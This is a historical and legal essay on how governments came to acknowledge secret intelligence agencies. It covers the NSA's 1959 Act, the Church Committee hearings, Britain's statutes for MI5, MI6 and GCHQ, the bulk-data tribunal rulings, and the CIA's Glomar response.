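Within about five years the name was appearing in ordinary government paperwork. An early example is a committee report to the U.S. Congress on a federal pay bill that provided for extra scientific posts at NSA and at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. The report dates from 1958 at the latest, because the aeronautics committee closed that year. The *U.S. Government Organization Manual*, the public directory of federal bodies, first mentioned NSA in 1957, according to Today in CLH's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*.

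The agency was also becoming harder to hide physically. Planners wanted to move it away from Washington in case of a Soviet atomic attack, and first chose Fort Knox in Kentucky. Many employees did not want to uproot their families, so the planners settled on Fort Meade in Maryland, where the agency began occupying buildings in the late 1950s. The agency offered employees field trips to see the construction.

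This shows that officials could print the agency's name in unclassified documents, although none of it was an announcement. A few years later, the NRO's staff could not print their own office's name in such documents.

The clearest acknowledgment came on May 29, 1959, when the president approved an act of Congress that named the agency. NSA's managers wanted freedom from the rules that governed most federal jobs, and they needed legislation to get it. The opening sections of the *National Security Agency Act of 1959* let the defense secretary create posts at the agency and fill them without regard to the civil service laws. The Senate Committee on Post Office and Civil Service handled the bill. Its report, *Providing certain administrative authorities for National Security Agency, and for other purposes*, was public and listed in the government's monthly catalogue of publications.

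The next year, two of the agency's cryptologists, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union and described its work at a press conference in Moscow. The House Committee on Un-American Activities investigated how this had happened. In 1964 Congress passed a law on security checks for the agency's employees, and exempted the powers it granted from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish information about their rules and decisions. Congress was again legislating openly about the agency while excusing it from a usual disclosure requirement. Hudec, in *Provision of Cryptologic Information to the Congress*, an article for NSA's own staff, treats that exemption as important.

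### What section 6 protects

The most important part of the U.S. Congress' *National Security Agency Act of 1959* is section 6. As the section now reads, nobody may interpret any law as requiring "the disclosure of the organization or any function" of NSA, of anything about its activities, or of who its employees are, how many it has, and what their job titles and pay are. The only exception kept some existing requirements to report on certain posts.

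The last part of the protection fits a law about hiring, because civil service rules would otherwise have required the agency to publish details of its staff. The first part goes much further, since Congress was in effect telling the public that the agency existed and that nobody could use the law to find out what it did.

Section 6 removes the agency's duty to disclose but leaves it free to publish what it likes. A separate statute, which Congress passed in 1951, makes it a crime to reveal classified information about communications intelligence.

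Section 6 also differs from classification, and is in some ways stronger, because officials can rely on it without predicting that disclosure would cause damage. As Hudec points out, it lets NSA withhold sensitive information that is not classified. An employee's job title, for example, is protected because the employee works for NSA, whether or not anyone could use it to do harm.

Congress had passed a law to help the agency hire people, but no law described the agency's job. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the agency in 1975, noted that NSA had no statutory charter and that its responsibilities rested entirely on executive directives, the first issued in the 1950s. NSA was therefore much like the invented message-reading bureau described earlier, except that the public knew NSA's name and had only a loose idea of its function.

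The provision is still in force. NSA released Hudec's article with a deletion marked at the end, citing the 1959 Act. The section permits secrecy but does not require it, so the agency can change its mind about what to release. In late 1998, Richelson asked for the organization chart of the agency's operations directorate and received it, largely intact, within three weeks. In April 2001, he asked for the chart of the same directorate under its new name. The agency took three years to answer, and the chart it sent showed only the name of the director.

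NSA won a recent court case over the USS *Liberty* without needing section 6, because the records at issue belonged to Congress. The *Liberty* collected signals for NSA, and Israeli forces attacked it in June 1967, killing thirty-four Americans. Michelle Kinnucan asked NSA for two volumes of a House Appropriations Committee report related to the attack, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court for the western states, ruled against her. The court's opinion, *Kinnucan v. National Security Agency* (Bress, 2026), begins by distinguishing agency records, which FOIA covers, from congressional ones. According to LAW.co's summary, also titled *Kinnucan v. National Security Agency* (2026), the judges found that Congress had shown a clear intent to control the report through the way it marked the report and kept it unreleased. It was not unusual for NSA to hold Congress's papers. For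 a number of years it stored the classified records that congressional committees had gathered about codebreaking, because Congress had no secure place to keep them.

### Suing for the founding document

For more than twenty years the public could know about NSA but could not read the Truman memorandum that created it. Louis Kruh, an author and cryptologist, wrote to the White House in February 1973 to ask for the memorandum, which he needed for an article on the agency's origins. The Defense Department recommended against release. The acting archivist of the United States refused the request in July, and an interagency committee rejected Kruh's appeal in September, saying that current directives still reflected the memorandum's contents.

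Kruh sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled against him without reading the memorandum in *Kruh v. General Services Administration*, Neaher (1974). The Supreme Court had decided the year before that judges could not question whether a document's classification was reasonable, so Neaher only had to confirm that the memorandum was classified Top Secret. His opinion gave the memorandum's date, its author and the officials who received it, and described it as the document that established NSA. The opinion was published the year before the hearing that supposedly revealed the agency.

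Congress then amended FOIA to let judges examine whether a document was properly classified, and Kruh tried again. So did Morton Halperin, a former member of the National Security Council's staff. In August 1975 an interagency committee was about to review the memorandum's classification. Internal papers show that Jeanne Davis, the council's staff secretary, feared the committee would recommend a lower level or even release. She wrote that either result "would supply ammunition for Halperin". Kissinger wrote to the committee on August 26 to ask for a postponement, arguing that repeated reviews had all concluded that the memorandum should stay Top Secret.

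The council's staff had a better defense available. In an unsigned note dated August 21, a council official recorded saying in a telephone call that the first line of defense was FOIA's Exemption 3, which relies on other statutes, and that attention to classification rules would only confuse the issues. In other words, the government preferred not to argue about damage if it could rely on section 6. That choice proved sensible on September 18, just over three weeks after Kissinger's letter, when officials lowered the memorandum from Top Secret to Secret and so removed the argument for the higher level.

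Neaher (1976) decided the second case, *Kruh v. General Services Administration*, under section 6. He held that the memorandum concerned NSA's organization, functions and activities, and that the 1974 amendments to FOIA had not weakened the statute that protected them. He did not have to decide whether release would do harm, though the government had submitted sworn statements on that point. Davis predicted "serious damage", and NSA's director, Lieutenant General Lew Allen, believed that foreign nations did not know certain details in the memorandum. But to show that section 6 applied, the two also had to describe what the memorandum did, and Neaher printed much of their description. Readers of the decision learned that the memorandum made NSA a separate agency within the Defense Department and put the defense secretary in charge of communications intelligence for the whole government.

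The text of the memorandum became public between October 1976, when that ruling was made, and February 1990, when CJS posted it in full, labeled as a FOIA release. The copy in Kissinger's file carries a stamp from 2013, but by then the text had been public for more than twenty years. A declassified version of the committee study behind the memorandum was in print by 1981, so readers could see why Truman's advisers had wanted the agency, perhaps before they could read his order.

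Kruh lost twice, but his case shows one practical use of acknowledgment. He knew the agency involved and the date of the document he wanted, so the government had to answer him and defend its refusal in court. People who asked about the NRO in those years got only a stock reply.

### Known but silent

Although the agency's existence was public, people joked that NSA stood for "No Such Agency". NSA's *No Such Agency*, an article in a series for the agency's fiftieth anniversary, attributes the joke to an aversion to the press. Most senior officials in the early decades thought that any public discussion of codebreaking would make foreign governments more careful with their own communications. Another version of the joke, "Never Say Anything", describes this policy of silence better.

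This reasoning supports silence about particular targets and methods much more strongly than silence about an agency that defectors had already described in Moscow. A government that learns its code is broken can change it, and an interception program can lose years of work in a day. Satellites were less vulnerable to disclosure, since a country that knew about them could do little to stop them passing overhead.

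The agency did have press staff. Its director, Marshall Carter, appointed a part-time liaison officer to the Pentagon's public affairs office in November 1965, and the post became full time a year later. Even in the late 1980s, according to the anniversary article, the staff understood their job as making journalists go away, "with a smile, if possible". The article also includes a story that its author thought was probably untrue, in which the agency's senior lawyer offered to handle Allen's public relations in the 1970s. Allen supposedly replied that this would be a bad career move, because he did not intend to have any public relations.

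David Kahn tested the policy in 1967 with *The Codebreakers*, a history of more than a thousand pages with a long chapter on NSA. He wrote the chapter from the few open sources, and the agency's historians later found it full of mistakes. Senior officials discussed how to limit the damage they expected and concluded that they could only wait. They told their employees and the military's codebreaking units not to comment, which also meant that nobody who knew better could correct Kahn's mistakes.

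According to Hudec, Congress also showed little interest in the agency before the 1970s. The armed services committees sometimes reviewed the protection of American communications in open session but discussed interception only in closed session. The House Appropriations Committee asked the most questions and, because it controlled the money, usually got the information it requested. Individual members had no right to information. Officials read the 1951 secrecy statute to mean that only a committee with authority over the subject could demand it, and only in closed session.

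NSA was subject to some oversight throughout these years, since some people outside the executive branch could question it and knew whom to question. But the public could not learn what the committees had asked, and events in 1975 suggest that they had not asked enough.

### The hearings of 1975

In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate the intelligence agencies, and the House set up another, which Otis Pike of New York later led. Each committee held at least one public session on NSA. Allen testified before the Church Committee on October 29. *Today in CLH* describes this as the first public testimony to Congress by a head of the agency.

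Allen testified mainly about the watch lists. Other agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, had given NSA the names of people and groups, and its analysts had searched intercepted international communications for those names without warrants. Many of the Americans on the lists were opponents of the Vietnam War or other political activists, whom officials suspected of having foreign support. From 1969 the agency ran much of this work under the codename MINARET. Allen testified that between 1967 and 1973 the lists had included about 1,650 American names, about 450 of them on a drug-trafficking list. The agency had issued about 3,900 reports from the searches. Allen had stopped the practice in the autumn of 1973, shortly after he became director, when the attorney general questioned whether it was legal.

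SHAMROCK was older than NSA. In August 1945 the Army's codebreakers asked the three main American companies that carried international telegrams to keep supplying copies of them, as they had during the war. The companies were RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International. NSA took over the arrangement in 1952 and ran it until May 1975. In the program's last few years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. People who sent a telegram abroad had no reason to think that the government might get a copy, and they would not have learned this from the 1959 Act.

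The executive branch fought hard to keep SHAMROCK out of the public hearings. Hudec describes a long argument over whether the 1951 secrecy statute allowed any open session on NSA. The committee's leaders asked the Congressional Research Service, whose lawyers reached no firm conclusion but said that the agency might be right and that senators might even face prosecution. The members were badly divided and voted several times against going public. Church won a vote after the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the committee could decide the question itself. He disclosed the program in open session on November 6. Several members of the minority protested that he had broken the law. NSA's officials did not have to attend that part of the hearing, since they too might have faced criminal penalties for participating.

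A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug of New York was investigating the same arrangement with the telegraph companies, and had more trouble. Senior officials refused to testify, so the subcommittee subpoenaed employees of the three companies, several FBI employees and one NSA employee, whose name appeared on a company document. The Pentagon authorized the NSA employee to state his name and little else, and a Justice Department lawyer came with him to explain why. The subcommittee voted to charge him with contempt of Congress, but the full committee and the House did not support the charge.

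### What was new in 1975

Before these hearings in October 1975, the government had named NSA in a directory and a statute, set up a press office for it, and defended its founding memorandum in court. The claim that the hearings first acknowledged the agency is therefore true only of its activities.

| Item | Before the hearings | What the hearings added |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and name | Public in a statute and a court decision | Nothing |
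| Mission | Known in outline from defectors, books and press reports | Public testimony from the director |
| Watch lists of Americans | Secret | An account from the director, with numbers |
| Copying of telegrams | Secret, though reporters had begun to uncover it | Church's disclosure, over the executive's objection |
| Founding memorandum | Classified | Nothing |
| Organization and staff | Protected by section 6 | Little |

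Allen spoke for the agency, so his testimony about the watch lists was a full official acknowledgment. Church could speak for his committee but not for the executive branch, so his disclosure of the telegram program did not have the same legal standing. This distinction mattered very little to the public. Either way, people learned that companies had been handing over their telegrams, and they could object to it.

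SHAMROCK continued for about sixteen years after the 1959 Act, and the watch lists developed entirely within that period. Anyone could find out that the NSA existed, but this made no visible difference to either program. Public knowledge of the agency's existence was not enough to hold it to account. It probably helped once senators decided to investigate, because they had an agency to name in their hearings and a director to summon. But they also needed access to the agency's secrets and the votes to publish some of them over the president's objection.

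### From the hearings to a surveillance law

President Gerald Ford issued an executive order on intelligence activities in February 1976. In May the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, with power over budgets and legislation and a procedure for releasing secrets, and the House created its own the following year. Jimmy Carter's order of January 1978 required the heads of intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and to report illegal or improper activities to them. These arrangements gave outsiders a standing right to question NSA, a kind of oversight it had largely avoided since Truman's memorandum.

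Congress still had to decide when the government could listen to people inside the United States. In 1972 the Supreme Court had required warrants for surveillance of domestic groups but left open what rule applied to foreign powers and their agents. The Ford administration proposed a bill in 1976, and after two more years of negotiation President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on October 25, 1978. The Act created a court that meets in secret, and the government needed approval from one of the court's judges for most electronic surveillance inside the country for foreign intelligence. The judge had to find probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or an agent of one.

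The Act addressed some of what the hearings had exposed, since a name on another agency's list would no longer be enough to justify targeting an American at home. It gave most of the job of checking the NSA to people with security clearances. A person whose messages the agency had intercepted would usually not learn of the judge's decision or be able to argue against it. The Act left most interception abroad, which was the bulk of the agency's work, to executive orders and internal rules. Disputes over NSA surveillance after 2001 were partly about where the Act's limits lay.

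The Church Committee had also considered a statute to set out what NSA and the other intelligence agencies could do. Members of Congress drafted long bills, but their discussions had stalled by 1980. Congress passed only the part about reporting to the intelligence committees and left Section 6 unchanged.

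## Avowal in Britain: from silence to statute

Congress named the NSA in a statute in 1959, but Britain's Parliament did not legislate for any of the country's three main intelligence agencies until 1989. The Security Service (MI5) works against spies and terrorists inside the country, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) gathers intelligence abroad, and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts communications, as the NSA does. In Britain, officially admitting that such a body exists is called "avowal", a term lawyers now also use for admitting a power or an activity.

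### Agencies without a statute

MI5 began before the First World War as a War Office unit for catching German spies. For decades its only charter was an instruction from a minister. In September 1952 the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, sent its director-general a six-paragraph directive, which appears in full in the European Commission of Human Rights' *Hewitt and Harman v. the United Kingdom* (1989). The directive limited MI5 to "the Defence of the Realm as a whole" and told the director-general to keep the service free of political bias. It also preserved a convention that ministers did not concern themselves with the details of particular cases, even though the home secretary was responsible for the service.

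A statute may have seemed unnecessary because the government did not claim any special powers for MI5's staff, who, unlike police or customs officers, had the same legal position as private citizens. Ministers authorized telephone taps under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without an act of Parliament. This arrangement was harder to defend if MI5 did things that private citizens could not lawfully do. In a Commons debate in 1988, the Labour MP Eric Heffer cited a memoir whose author described breaking into a communist's home with other officers to look in a box under the man's bed, and finding his marriage certificate inside.

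Ministers usually refused to discuss the agencies, and Parliament mostly accepted this, as it accepted silence on some defence projects such as Chevaline, a hidden missile upgrade. But the government did disclose some information about MI5. In 1963 it published a report on the service by Lord Denning, a senior judge, which included the 1952 directive, so the public could read MI5's instructions twenty-six years before the service had a statute.

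### The Prime case and GCHQ

Ministers had to talk about GCHQ because of a spy, Geoffrey Prime, who worked there from 1968 to 1977 and gave the Soviet Union much of what he knew about signals intelligence. On July 20, 1982, after prosecutors charged him, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that he had been on GCHQ's staff, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. GCHQ was already an open secret, and that month the Christian Science Monitor's *Espionage case brings uproar in Parliament* called it the "nerve-center" of British intelligence.

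In a written answer on May 12, 1983, Thatcher said that GCHQ protected military and official communications and supplied signals intelligence to support defence and foreign policy, and that the foreign secretary was responsible for it (Hansard, 1983). She had named GCHQ before, so the new information was mainly about its functions. The Soviets already knew far more about the agency than the answer revealed. Thatcher also accepted recommendations for stricter vetting, more random searches of staff and a trial of lie detectors. These measures might stop another spy like Prime, but they gave the public no new way to question the agency.

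It is debatable whether this was the moment of avowal. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance, treated GCHQ as "not formally acknowledged" in 1984. It said that the statutes of 1989 and 1994 acknowledged MI5 and GCHQ respectively. The judges seem to have meant recognition in law. If an authoritative public statement is enough, the government had acknowledged GCHQ by 1982, and arguably MI5 by 1963.

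### A statute for MI5

Home Secretary Douglas Hurd introduced the Security Service Bill on November 23, 1988 (Hansard, 1988). He opened the main debate three weeks later by remarking that a month earlier nobody had suspected such a reform was coming (Hansard, 1988).

The bill, which became the Security Service Act 1989, defined MI5's functions and required its director-general to ensure that the service did nothing to further the interests of a political party. It allowed the home secretary to issue warrants for entering property, which gave MI5 legal cover for entries that would otherwise have been trespass. A judge, acting as commissioner, would review those warrants and report to Parliament. People who thought MI5 had acted against them could complain to a tribunal without offering evidence.

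Hurd rejected a parliamentary oversight committee. He argued that terrorists were expert at piecing together scraps of information, so nobody could safely separate policy from operations, or total resources from how MI5 spent them. A committee without access to secrets would learn little that mattered, and one with access would have to "report in monosyllables". Dale Campbell-Savours, a Labour MP, replied that congressional committees in Washington examined intelligence budgets and that, according to an adviser there, the Senate committee had never leaked. The dilemma Hurd described was real, because members who know secrets cannot tell voters much about them. But the government in which he later served as foreign secretary created a committee to examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy, which suggests that policy was easier to separate from operations than he had claimed.

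### How much Europe forced

Britain had signed the European Convention on Human Rights, and people could bring complaints against the government to the Convention's institutions in Strasbourg. Article 8 protects private life. A government may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and when necessary for a purpose such as national security. The interference must have a basis in domestic law that is accessible to the public, makes the interference reasonably foreseeable and contains safeguards against arbitrary use. An agency that ran on ministerial instructions had difficulty meeting these requirements, even if the instructions were public.

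The pressure is easiest to trace in telephone tapping. On August 2, 1984, in *Malone v The United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that English law on tapping did not meet the Convention's requirements. The next year Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act, which put tapping warrants on a statutory basis and appointed a judicial commissioner to check them. Hurd used that system as his model for MI5.

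The evidence for MI5 itself is more circumstantial. In March 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer, said on television that the service had files on Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, who had worked for the National Council for Civil Liberties, which MI5 regarded as communist-controlled. Massiter said in a sworn statement that there was no evidence that Harman sympathized with the Communist Party, but that "communist sympathiser" was the only category available for her. Hewitt and Harman took their case to Strasbourg that September. The government would neither confirm nor deny the allegations.

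The case continued despite that answer. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before they could reach the Court, required the women to show only that secret surveillance was an established practice and that MI5 had probably collected information about their private lives. They did not have to prove that MI5 had files on them. A leak could therefore help people challenge an activity that the government had not avowed.

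The Commission declared the complaint admissible on May 12, 1988, and asked for further arguments by August. The government sent none, and in November it introduced the bill. In February 1990 Hurd's successor, David Waddington, said in Hansard (1990) that the Act made the law on MI5 "fully consistent" with the Convention. Given this sequence, ministers probably expected to lose and wanted a statute in place. But Hurd refused to discuss the case in the debate, and he gave a different reason for the complaints system. MI5's staff had been able to take concerns to an independent counsellor since November 1987, and Hurd argued that now that outsiders would have a tribunal, there was less excuse for publishing rumors and allegations about the service. The government had recently fought in court to suppress *Spycatcher*, a former MI5 officer's memoir, so this motive was probably real too.

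The Commission later found that MI5 had breached the Convention in Hewitt and Harman's case, according to Statewatch's *European Court back MI5*, but suggested that the new tribunal should give them an effective remedy. The tribunal confirmed that MI5 still held the files, as Statewatch's *MI5 defies EC ruling* reports, but said it had no authority to judge the decision to keep them. The women complained to Strasbourg again, and in September 1993 the Commission rejected their application as inadmissible.

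### MI6 and the Act of 1994

In January 1992 Prime Minister John Major was still telling MPs that he did not normally comment on intelligence matters (Hansard, *Secret service*, 1992). On May 6 he acknowledged MI6's "continuing existence" in the Commons (Major, *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the Loyal Address*, 1992). He outlined its work, explained that the foreign secretary appointed its chief, named the current chief as Sir Colin McColl, and promised a statute. TIME reported that *Who's Who* had until then listed McColl as a Foreign Office counsellor.

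Major presented this announcement, like the publication of a list of cabinet committees, as part of a campaign against needless secrecy. No spy scandal had prompted it. He deliberately separated admitting that MI6 existed from discussing its operations, much as the Pentagon did for the NRO four months later. According to Statewatch's *MI6*, an MI6 welfare officer wrote to former staff that the "avowal of the Service" did not change their duty to say nothing about it. *Secret Intelligence Services* (Flynn, 1992), a motion signed by about fifty MPs, welcomed the "minute progress to glasnost" but regretted that members still could not ask where the agencies' London offices were.

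The announcement gave MI6 no new overseer. A week later Flynn asked whether Parliament would scrutinize the services, and Major cited ministers and the existing commissioners and tribunals (Hansard, 1992). In July Hurd, now foreign secretary, confirmed that GCHQ would get a statutory basis together with MI6 (Hansard, 1992).

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 set out the functions of MI6 and GCHQ and required their heads to ensure that the agencies collected only the information they needed for those functions. It also created the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians appointed by the prime minister. That July Major told the Commons that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ were all "avowed" and that the committee would examine their expenditure, administration and policy, according to Hansard's *Intelligence service*. The government also published the agencies' combined budget each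 year.

| Step | Legal basis | Complaints route | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 statement on GCHQ | None | None | No new one |
| 1989 Act for MI5 | Functions, limits and property warrants | Tribunal | Judicial commissioner |
| 1992 statement on MI6 | Promised | None of its own | No new one |
| 1994 Act for MI6 and GCHQ | Functions and limits | Tribunal | Judicial commissioner; parliamentary committee for all three agencies |

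The statutes, not the two statements, brought new checks on the agencies. MI6 received its statute only two years after the government acknowledged it, whereas Australia acknowledged its Secret Intelligence Service in 1977, after a royal commission had examined the country's intelligence agencies, and did not give it a statute until 2001.

### Secret uses of a public power

By 1994 legislation described the agencies' functions, but the government still hid some of what they did. One hidden method relied on section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which let ministers give telephone companies orders in the interests of national security. Ministers had to show Parliament each order unless they thought disclosure would be harmful, and they could forbid the companies to reveal it. Readers of the Act could therefore tell that secret orders were possible, but not what those orders required.

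From 1998, and regularly from 2001, foreign secretaries used section 94 to obtain bulk communications data for GCHQ. Home secretaries did the same for MI5 from 2005. These records showed who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Most of the records were about people of no interest to the agencies. Parliament had passed section 94 before Britain had commercial mobile telephones or public internet access, when communications data was little more than subscriber details and billing records.

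All three agencies also held bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information such as passport, travel and financial records. Most of the people in them were of no intelligence interest. The agencies searched several datasets together to identify suspects and find links between them. In an internal policy of October 2010, MI5 rated its holding of bulk financial data a "HIGH corporate risk" because there was "no public expectation" that it had such data.

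Ministers avowed the personal datasets in March 2015, through a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee. They avowed the bulk collection of communications data on November 4, 2015, when they presented a draft surveillance bill to Parliament. The committee already knew about the communications data, and a judicial commissioner had been consulted on it as early as 2004. Some delegated oversight therefore existed for years before the public knew about the collection.

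### The ruling of October 2016

Privacy International, a campaign group, brought a case about the personal datasets in June 2015 and added the section 94 orders that September, two months before ministers avowed how they used them. On October 17, 2016, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that section 94 allowed ministers to collect communications data in bulk. But it found that both practices had violated Article 8 until they were avowed, on March 12, 2015, for the datasets and November 4, 2015, for the communications data.

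The tribunal's main reason was that the public could not have foreseen either practice. It accepted that some internal rules could stay unpublished, or "below the waterline", if the public had enough information to understand roughly how much discretion officials had and how they used it. Before avowal, neither practice had a published code or anything close to one. The government argued that people could have inferred both practices from the agencies' broad legal powers. The tribunal disagreed, and noted that governments had passed up several chances to tell Parliament about the section 94 orders, including a major surveillance law in 2000.

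Independent oversight also mattered, and it differed between the two practices. Two commissioners split responsibility for the communications data, and one of them had mostly checked how officials accessed the data rather than the orders to collect it. The tribunal found this oversight inadequate until after July 2015. But it was satisfied with the oversight of the personal datasets by Sir Mark Waller, who had inspected them twice a year since December 2010 and reported on them in confidential annexes. The datasets still failed the test, because under this ruling good secret oversight could not make up for the public's ignorance of them.

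The tribunal accepted the practice as lawful from the day the committee's report appeared in March 2015, although the detailed rules for the personal datasets stayed secret until November. The report had admitted that the agencies held the datasets and described how they used them and what controls applied. A one-line admission would probably not have satisfied the tribunal.

Avowal was not always necessary either. In an earlier case about hacking, the tribunal found that the public could foresee GCHQ's interference with computers even before the government admitted it, because a statute allowed such interference and a published code covered it. The law therefore requires that people can learn in general terms what the state may do to them and what limits apply. Official acknowledgment is the usual way to meet that requirement, but a sufficiently clear public law may also do so.

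### What later rulings changed

Privacy International questioned how the foreign secretary had made the section 94 orders, and in a judgment of July 23, 2018, the tribunal revised its view that the collection of communications data had been lawful from November 2015. A GCHQ witness first testified that officials had a "purely formal" role because the foreign secretary always decided which data the companies had to supply. When the tribunal asked for details, he corrected himself. Many orders covered all communications on a company's network, and GCHQ chose what it wanted and sometimes told the company only orally.

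The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2018) called such an order a "carte blanche" in form and held that most of the relevant orders from 2001 to 2012 were unlawful. Some had remained in force until the foreign secretary replaced them on October 14, 2016, so the tribunal moved the date from which it considered the orders lawful to that month. It found no evidence that GCHQ had taken more data than it had described to the foreign secretary, and it declined to cancel the orders or grant any other remedy.

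During public litigation, the tribunal's request for details turned up facts that a commissioner with access to the files had missed. The commissioner had reported in July 2016 that supporting documents specified the data and that the foreign secretary had approved each change, but the tribunal found that this was not always so. The central problem was that the orders themselves did not specify the data, and the commissioner had already recommended that they should. Privacy International's claim, in EDRi's *UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal finds the regime for bulk communications data* (2021), that the unlawfulness would have stayed secret without its work is therefore a little too strong.

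European Union law then set a stricter standard. In October 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that member states could not require companies to hand over communications data in a "general and indiscriminate" way, even for national security. Britain had left the union, but the ruling still bound the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. On July 22, 2021, in *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors*, the tribunal declared section 94 incompatible with EU law. The government conceded that the section lacked clear rules, a time limit on orders and binding independent review, none of which avowal had supplied. Parliament had already repealed the section in a 2016 act, effective February 2019. The tribunal left the consequences of its ruling for a later hearing.

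The 2018 judgment also dealt with the agencies' alleged sharing of bulk data with foreign partners, which the government has still not avowed. Edward Snowden, a former American contractor, had leaked documents on the subject in 2013, but the tribunal held that his disclosures could not amount to avowal. It accepted the government's refusal to confirm or deny the sharing and assumed for the sake of argument that the sharing took place. A majority found the safeguards adequate. Two members dissented, and their reasons are in a judgment closed to the public.

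This use of assumed facts lets British judges examine an activity that ministers will not admit. But somebody must first suspect the activity and bring a case. GCHQ had been receiving bulk data under the section 94 orders, on and off, for seventeen years before Privacy International brought one.

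## Neither confirm nor deny: the Glomar response

The British tribunal decides whether secret activities are lawful, but American judges in FOIA cases usually decide the narrower question of whether an agency must say if it holds any records on a subject. An agency that refuses to say gives a Glomar response, named after the ship the CIA used to try to raise a Soviet submarine. Only an acknowledged agency can give this response on its own behalf, but it can use it to hide the existence of a program, a contract or a relationship, much as classification once hid the existence of whole agencies.

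### The burglary and the request

The CIA's submarine project became public because of a burglary. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981), a handful of armed men overpowered a guard and burned their way into Howard Hughes's safe, which held a document describing the project. A garbled account appeared in the *Los Angeles Times*. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, thought he could still contain the story, since the Japanese had not acted when the *Chicago Tribune* revealed during the Second World War that the United States was reading their naval code. Colby and his colleagues briefed editors, who promised in return to hold the story until someone else published it. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the three main television networks agreed. The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story on March 18, 1975.

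President Gerald Ford met his advisers the next day to discuss a response. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story because he considered the operation "a major American accomplishment", according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified documents. The government stayed silent. In his autobiography, Colby later used the U-2 affair to explain the risk of confirming the story. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, already knew about the U-2 spy flights in 1960, but he later wrote that he called off a summit that year because President Eisenhower publicly admitted approving them.

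Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, was more interested in Colby's dealings with the press than in the submarine. On March 21 she asked the CIA for all its records of attempts to persuade journalists not to publish. The agency refused in April and again on appeal in May, when it said that government involvement in the activities she had asked about "can neither be confirmed nor denied". The Office of Government Information Services quotes a longer and more famous version, in which the CIA adds that "hypothetically" any such records would be classified. The office cites the 1976 court opinion in Phillippi's case, but the opinion does not contain those words.

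*neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025) traces the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" to an 1828 Philadelphia newspaper, whose editor used it to avoid discussing allegations about President John Quincy Adams. The Boston and Maine Railroad gave the same answer about its plans in 1911, as did Ford in 1916 when reporters asked about the price of the Model T. A company that answers this way is only declining to comment, whereas the CIA was claiming a legal right to withhold even a yes or no from someone whom a statute entitled to ask.

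### What the appeals court required in 1976

Phillippi sued, and the CIA gave the trial judge two sealed affidavits, which her lawyers could not read. He ruled for the agency in December 1975, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). The judges accepted that an agency could sometimes give a Glomar response, which Phillippi had not disputed. She had complained that the CIA should have had to defend its position in public. Later accounts often say that the courts simply upheld the CIA's response, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press does in *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*.

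Judge J. Skelly Wright compared the case to a dispute over a single document that reads either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". In an ordinary FOIA case the judge can examine the withheld papers privately. Here there were no papers to examine, so the judge might have to rely on secret affidavits that explained the refusal. Wright thought this was a poor way to decide a case, because nobody with an interest in disclosure could criticize what the agency had told the judge. He therefore set out an order of steps:

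1. The agency files a public affidavit that explains its refusal in as much detail as possible.
2. The requester can challenge the explanation, and can question the agency where its position is unclear.
3. The judge considers secret evidence only after that, and only if necessary.

The court also rejected an argument that would have made these steps pointless. A 1949 law excuses the CIA from disclosing the "functions" of its personnel, and the agency's lawyers suggested that this let it withhold any information about its activities. The majority replied that this would exempt the CIA from FOIA altogether, and read the law as protecting mainly the agency's internal structure. Judge George MacKinnon accepted the agency's argument in dissent.

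By then the government was struggling to keep its account consistent. In a Los Angeles tax case, it had filed documents showing that it owned the ship and that a contractor was to operate it under the pretense of commercial mining. Wright wrote in his opinion that the link between the CIA's press contacts and the remaining secrets was "less than self-evident", and he suggested that the agency might change its mind if it had to explain itself publicly.

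In May 1977 the new Carter administration gave up the original Glomar response after about two years, acknowledging that the CIA had run the project and had tried to suppress the story. The agency admitted to having 154 documents of the kind Phillippi had requested. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4.

Phillippi kept suing for the deleted passages and lost in 1981. By then the government had admitted the project but not its purpose or results. Judge Malcolm Wilkey pointed out that the public had first believed a story about mining and then one about a submarine. He reasoned that the second story might also be a cover, and that the CIA might have pretended to suppress it to make it convincing. When Phillippi's lawyers showed that the French edition of Colby's memoir described the salvage, Wilkey suggested that this too could have been planted. He wrote that the government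 might still have a good deal to conceal, and that if it had nothing, "that itself may be worth hiding".

This reasoning is hard to answer, because any evidence that a secret is out can also be evidence of a deception. It also seems to have been wrong about the ship. Bennett (2024) notes that in 1992 the CIA acknowledged finding human remains aboard the submarine, although he leaves open whether the ship was part of some larger effort. The National Security Archive later used FOIA to obtain the CIA's secret history of the project, which describes an attempt to salvage a submarine.

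### Why the answer has to be the same in both cases

A Glomar response protects a secret only if the agency gives the same response when it has nothing to hide. Suppose a reporter asks an intelligence agency for records of secret dealings with each of ten companies, and the agency works with two of them. If officials reply "no records" about the other eight and refuse to answer about those two, they reveal the agency's partners. If they refuse all ten requests, the reporter learns nothing about which companies work with the agency.

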